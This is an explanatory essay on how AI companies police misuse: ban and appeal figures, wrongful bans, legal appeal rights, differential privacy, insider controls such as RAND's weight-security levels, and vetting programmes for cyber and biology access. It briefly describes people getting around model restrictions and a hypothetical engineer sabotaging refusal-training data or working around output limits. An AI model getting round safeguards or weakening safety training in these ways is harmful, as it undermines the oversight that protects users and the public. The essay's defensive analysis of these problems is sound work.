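Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic doesn't explain either change. Its classifiers may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The older counts may not cover the same kinds of ban, because the 2025 edition mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

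The 10.6% success rate for appeals is a rough measure of how many bans were wrong, but it covers only people who appealed, and there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. It is not the false positive rate, because these figures leave out nearly all innocent accounts.

If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, about 0.4% of the bans would have been mistaken. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appeals succeeded, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. This second estimate is probably too high, since spammers with many disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. But some innocent users don't appeal either. They may open another account, move to a competitor or never find the appeal form, which Anthropic shows only to people who log in with the banned account.

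Reviewers can also repeat the original mistake, because they may read the same ambiguous conversation as the first reviewer and know no more about the person who wrote it. If they recognised only half of the innocent people who appealed, the 42,000 successful appeals would mean that 84,000 of the people who appealed, or 21%, were innocent.

Some bans are correct under the rules but affect people who meant no harm, such as a student who hides her location to get help with an essay. Appeals against these bans should fail. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and do not separate personal users from API customers. A ban on a study app with 5,000 students might count as one account.

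Anthropic could better estimate how many bans are mistaken by inviting a random sample of banned users to explain themselves, whether or not they had appealed. Many offenders would lie or ignore the invitation, but reviewers would at least hear from innocent people who had given up on getting their accounts back.

### Who looks like an offender?

Security testers look like attackers because they do much of the same work. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* warns that legitimate security work may trigger one model's safeguards, and the company offers a verification programme for organisations that do such work. In September 2024, OpenAI sent a warning to Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programmes for finding flaws in AI systems, after he tried to get around its model's restrictions. He may have breached OpenAI's terms, but his purpose was to find weaknesses.

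Biologists and chemists can keep their accounts but lose access to a stronger model for some of their questions. Anthropic sends some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The overall rate could be this low even if a small group were affected much more often. If biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and half of theirs went to the weaker model, they would add only half a percentage point to the total.

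Anthropic did not originally tell users when this happened. It agreed to do so after a backlash (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without a notice, a virologist might think the best model available had given her a poor answer, and she would have no reason to appeal.

A journalist investigating romance scams might paste in the scammers' messages and ask for a translation, which is also what a scammer would do. A novelist might ask how a character could poison a guest without anyone noticing. Either could explain the request, but the journalist might have to reveal a confidential source to do it. Outsiders can check few such cases, since the provider keeps its evidence private and the user decides what to disclose.

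Shared networks and devices can connect innocent people to someone else's misuse, or make one person look like several. In an online discussion, a Claude user described losing an account while travelling in the United States, possibly while using a virtual private network. Another user, LazyCoder20, replied that five accounts on one device had all been banned, and complained that Anthropic doesn't specify the cause. Nobody has verified either story, and both users may have left something out. But providers look for shared devices and hidden locations when searching for networks of fake accounts, so mistakes like these are plausible.

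### The father whom Google reported

The best-documented mistaken ban happened outside chatbots. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and his phone automatically copied them to his Google account. A classifier flagged them as possible child abuse images, and a human reviewer agreed. Google closed his account and reported him. The New York Times described the case in August 2022, identifying him only as Mark.

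Mark lost his emails, contacts and son's baby pictures, and he also lost his phone number because he used Google's mobile service. The San Francisco police obtained his Google data with a warrant, investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google had already rejected his appeal, and it still refused to restore the account after he told the company that the police had cleared him. A father in Houston had a very similar experience.

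The classifier, the reviewer and the appeal all failed to clear Mark. A message from his doctor's office would have been better evidence than another look at the pictures.

AI companies now face the same problem. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse reports in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, the image matched one already known to investigators, which a parent's new photograph would almost never do. But 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued, which could make the same mistake as Google's. US law requires providers to report apparent child abuse images, so they are less free to wait for an explanation than when a customer asks a strange chemistry question.

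An innocent person whose account is closed need not lose as much as Mark did. Anthropic lets people with personal plans log in after a ban for breaking its usage policy, so that they can export their data or delete the account. The same option would have saved Mark's baby pictures, and it doesn't restore a guilty user's access to the model.

### What customers can demand in Europe and the United States

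The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give specific reasons when they suspend or close an account because of material the user provided, and to disclose whether they used automated tools to reach the decision. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

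A private conversation with a chatbot may not qualify for all of this. It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service, a question that also affects the duty to report crimes. A chatbot is even less likely to be an online platform, because nobody else sees the conversation. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act for only "certain features" of Claude.ai. One part of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers how its search provider blocks illegal web addresses, which has little relevance to customers banned for asking about chemistry.

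The GDPR may help more people. It lets people request a copy of their personal data. It also limits decisions that software makes alone, for customers as well as staff, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has agreed to it, they can still ask for a human review and contest the result. Losing access to a chatbot would probably not count as a serious effect for a customer who uses it for recipes, but it might for one whose income depends on it.

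The human reviewer also has to do more than approve what the software decided. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed its decisions to cut off several drivers over suspected fraud, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the staff's involvement hardly more than symbolic. In 2025, the EU's highest court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. An AI company could therefore not refuse to explain a decision simply because the explanation might help offenders.

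These data rights belong to individuals, but most API customers are companies. A banned company has to rely mainly on its contract. A freelance programmer who pays for an API account in her own name could use both her data rights and her contract.

In the United States, customers depend mostly on the provider's terms, which usually allow it to suspend an account it suspects of misuse. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services that restrict objectionable material in good faith, and courts have often dismissed lawsuits over bans from social media. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a company that bans a chatbot user, and few people would pay a lawyer to settle the question. Anthropic promises to answer appeals as soon as it can but sets no deadline.

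A provider can offer more than the law requires. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says Google may email a Gemini API customer to ask about the purpose of their requests, then temporarily limit the account before suspending it. A security tester could reply with a contract, and would lose nothing if Google accepted it. But Google says only that it may ask, so customers can't insist on being asked.

### Can a provider look for misuse without exposing individuals?

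Providers can have people read fewer conversations by first studying patterns across them, as Anthropic does with Clio. Google turns requests to its frontier models on Google Cloud into "anonymized shingles". A shingle is a short run of consecutive words or characters. If the same unusual run keeps appearing, an analyst can notice that many requests contain the same text without reading any of them in full.

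Removing names and discarding small groups, as Clio does in its ordinary use, does not guarantee privacy, because someone who already knows a lot about a person may still recognise her in a summary. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Software adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely if any one person's records had been different. The guarantee is:

chance of a result with her real records ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result with any other records in their place

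Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε hides each person better but needs more noise. Suppose 400 customers asked about a certain pesticide last month. With ε at 0.5, a standard method would change the count by about 2 on average, so the provider might publish 397 or 402. The count would still be useful, but nobody could tell from it whether a particular customer had asked. In 2025, researchers at Google described Urania, a system that groups and summarises chatbot conversations much as Clio does, but with this kind of guarantee.

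Differential privacy also prevents the provider from identifying an offender. A flag is useful only if it is much more likely when a customer's records show misuse than when they don't, and differential privacy limits the ratio of those two probabilities to e^ε. When ε is 1, a customer's own records can raise the estimated odds that she is an offender by a factor of at most about 2.7. If 1 account in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that a flagged account is harmful is still under 3 in 100,000.

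The limit also caps the detection rate at e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε at 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the hypothetical classifier for 10 million accounts would catch at most 0.27% of the 100 harmful ones, or less than one account on average. To catch 90 of them, as in the original example, the provider would have to raise ε to about 6.8. The result could then be 900 times more likely with a person's real records than with someone else's, so that person would have very little guaranteed protection.

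A company can make its protection look stronger than it is by protecting each conversation instead of each person. With ε at 0.1, one conversation could change the chance of a result by at most about 11%. But if the chemistry customer asked his forty questions in forty conversations, together they could change it by a factor of up to e^4, or about 55.

Differential privacy is more useful for measuring misuse and mistakes than for deciding whom to ban. A provider could publish counts, with random noise added, of how often it flags or bans verified biologists, security testers and other customers, without revealing who they are. But it would have to lift an account's protection to investigate that account. A log that reviewers cannot alter would at least let an auditor count how often the provider lifted protection and how often it then found no misuse.

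## Can companies limit harm without judging anyone's intent?

Companies can prevent some harm without finding out who intends it, by limiting what anyone can do alone. If nobody can copy model weights to a laptop, the company stops both a thief and an engineer who wants to work while traveling, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. Such limits work best against rare and dangerous actions. They also slow research and shut out some legitimate customers, and people can still do harm with the access they need for their work.

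### Least access, second approvals and protected logs

Under a security principle called least privilege, employees can open only what their current job requires. The engineer who copied 400 files could read another team's training methods, which she had never needed. With narrower access, she would have had to ask for those 20 files, and the company would have known her reason before she copied anything. A thief with her password would also have found less to steal. But people collect permissions as they change projects, so someone has to keep removing the old ones.

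Two-person approval applies to actions rather than files. In the earlier sabotage example, an engineer changes a filter for training data, and the new version also removes many examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose the company's system won't run the new filter until a second engineer approves it. He tests it on 10,000 of those examples, finds that only 900 remain, and sends the change back with a note about the faulty line. She corrects it within an hour. The model still learns to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody has to judge whether she wrote the line on purpose.

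However, if a rejection doesn't count against the author, a saboteur can simply try again. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of harmful changes and each attempt is independent. Her chance of getting at least one change through in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

If a harmful change has a 30% chance of passing review, the chance that at least one passes in four independent attempts is 76%. The company could count each engineer's rejected changes, but honest engineers who work on difficult code would also have many, so the count would be another weak signal of intent.

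Reviewers may also approve changes carelessly. If each of the imaginary company's 2,000 weekly changes takes 15 minutes to review, reviews take 500 hours a week, more than 12 full-time jobs. A tired reviewer who trusts the author may not test the filter at all, and an accomplice would approve it knowingly. The company can make collusion harder by assigning reviewers at random. A saboteur with one accomplice among 29 qualified colleagues would then get that accomplice about 3% of the time.

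Logs preserve evidence of a harmful action if nobody can secretly alter them, though they don't stop the action itself. In one common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone edits an old entry, the later codes no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the company should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't reach.

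### RAND's security levels

The US research organisation RAND (2024) describes five levels of security for protecting model weights and the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of controls that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access by job role; a log of who opened the weights |
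| 2 | Opportunistic professionals, but not insiders | Weights kept only on servers; logs that people can add to but not edit |
| 3 | Insiders, criminal gangs and industrial spies | Two-person approval for sensitive code; limits on copying weights; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data leaves; hardware protection for logs; occasional integrity tests of staff |
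| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, except in use for customers; supervision of everyone who enters |

A company at level 2 could therefore follow good industry practice and still be exposed to its own staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee. Stopping an employee recruited by a powerful state would presumably take level 4 or 5, since he might bring that state's tools and expertise. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

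At level 3, RAND recommends that at most 20 people be able to make copies of the weights, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Up to 50 people could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. There must also be no way to bypass approval, such as a command that forces a change through.

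A limit on output can work without any information about intent. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to steal a 1,000-gigabyte model. But a thief might manage with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, one researcher would need about eight years, and ten researchers working together would need ten months.

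These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real thefts. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom only two specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about output limits, which some thought very useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to research.

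RAND's levels cover the theft of weights but not sabotage. Its two-person approval rule applies to code that can access the weights or affects their security, so it might not cover the faulty data filter. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable set of levels for protecting models against tampering. They recommend that developers keep auditable records of the training data they used and its sources. These records would at least help investigators trace the change.

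### Compartments at OpenAI

By mid-2025, OpenAI was restricting access to sensitive work through what it called "information tenting", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it. The company also developed some projects on offline systems and used fingerprint scans. The arrangement frustrated some teams and slowed their collaboration.

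In a November 2026 Reuters article republished by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it had kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of its code. Both accounts may be true, since a company can forbid staff to discuss a project while leaving some of its code where they can read it. Outsiders can't check how much the shared repository reveals, and it is unclear from the sources exactly when access was broadest.

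Broad access also increases the harm that outsiders can do through an employee's account. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. Narrower permissions would have limited what the researchers could read, whether or not OpenAI noticed them.

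Research methods are harder to confine than model weights, because an employee can leave with a method in his head or give it away in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's security levels to techniques that make models better or cheaper. It treats compartments as the central protection against such leaks, because fewer people then know the whole method.

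### What tighter access costs research

AI researchers often make progress by reading one another's code and borrowing ideas from other projects. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. Yet OpenAI has reportedly given up some speed for security. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

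Tighter access can also slow safety research. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) needs full access to the weights, which would break its level 3 rules. A researcher looking for hidden behaviour might have to work in an isolated room or wait for a security team to approve a new tool. If compartments are too narrow, few people will know enough about a project to review its changes, and approval by a second person will become a formality.

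Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to add little burden. Their highest levels could restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would especially burden foreign staff with families abroad.

### Vetting customers for sensitive functions

Providers can limit access for customers too, by offering their models' most dangerous functions only to people and organisations they have checked. A security tester then doesn't have to prove her good intentions each time she asks for attack code. Vetting still involves some judgement of intent, because reviewers have to decide whether to believe applicants' descriptions of their work. But reviewers can use certificates and contracts, which a classifier reading a single question doesn't have.

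The basic check is identity verification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a user may have to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Organisations also give a registration number. This establishes who the customer is, but a verified customer may still want to build a weapon.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. Both companies keep some safeguards in place even for approved users. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications from organisations.

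| Programme | Who may apply | What they must show | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, their security work and basic account security | Malware analysis and checking for flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, company-controlled devices, and proof of expertise or past work | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
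| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Tests of systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cyber models and authorised attacks |
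| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | A research purpose that fits their mission, and their own controls on insiders | Biological research with OpenAI's general models |

OpenAI's biology programme makes its customers responsible for part of the insider problem. An approved laboratory must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the model, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI may not know the individual student using the model, so it depends on the laboratory to notice if that student starts asking about something other than their project.

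Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that approved researchers can use the model of that name, the company's most capable for biology and cybersecurity. Most other biologists still have to use a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

### How many applicants get in?

Neither company gives an acceptance rate in its description of its programmes. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Anthropic also says it extended Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for selected partners, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. That figure doesn't show how many applicants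 it turned away.

The best available account of an application comes from one security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), who said Claude blocked his work in the morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. He thought early approvals, under an earlier version of the programme, favoured people with published work and a link to a particular organisation, but he had no list of rejected applicants to compare with.

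An overall acceptance rate would not be enough to judge these programmes, because a low rate could result from either screening out criminals or needlessly rejecting researchers. The companies could publish separate rates for independent researchers, small firms and applicants from different countries, and have an outsider re-examine a random sample of refusals.

### Who gets shut out, and who gets in anyway

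Independent researchers can apply only for the lower cyber tiers, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show recent work. A new firm may struggle to build that record without the tools its established competitors already have. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

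Foreign organisations face further obstacles. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The concern about forced sharing is reasonable, because a government could make a local firm hand over its login. But an honest firm can't remove that risk by behaving better, and the people defending a hospital in such a country may end up with weaker tools than the criminals who attack it.

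Some harmful customers will still get in. A criminal might use a stolen identity, borrow an approved colleague's account or work for a genuine security firm. The companies try to make borrowed access less useful. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, which is harder to steal from a distance than a password. On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access, which it previously limited to seven days. Neither measure stops approved users from misusing their own accounts.

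Identity checks also create new collections of sensitive data. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, holds users' documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona also collects biometric measurements of users' faces. If someone steals these measurements, the victims can't replace them as they could a passport. Anthropic also requires most approved cyber users to let it retain their conversations, so a tester may give up some privacy to get better tools.

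### What detection still has to catch

Access limits do little against misuse that relies on ordinary functions. The Cambodian scammers mostly needed translation, advertisements and romantic conversation. A provider that reserved these for vetted customers would lose most of its business, so providers still have to look for suspicious combinations of requests and accounts.

Providers need to monitor vetted customers too, and most flags about them may be wrong. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a cyber programme and 100 of them intend harm. The provider accepts 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the harmful ones, leaving 7,920 honest users and 5 harmful ones. If a classifier has a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate, about 90% of its flags would be correct among all the applicants, but only about 36% among the accepted users. The provider would have only about 12 flags to examine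 and would know whom to contact about them, but it would also have refused 1,980 honest applicants.

Companies still have to detect harm that staff can do within their permissions. For example, one of the few engineers who can reach the weights might start looking for a way around the output limit, or a series of approved changes might weaken that limit. RAND recommends automatic anomaly detection and manual checks at level 3, so it expects monitoring to continue even with access controls in place.

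Access limits can make monitoring more accurate. Innocent engineers often copy large files, but few have any reason to send model weights to an outside server once the company has blocked such transfers and told everyone so. An attempt could still come from a badly written backup script, but because the transfer was blocked, an investigator has time to find out what happened.
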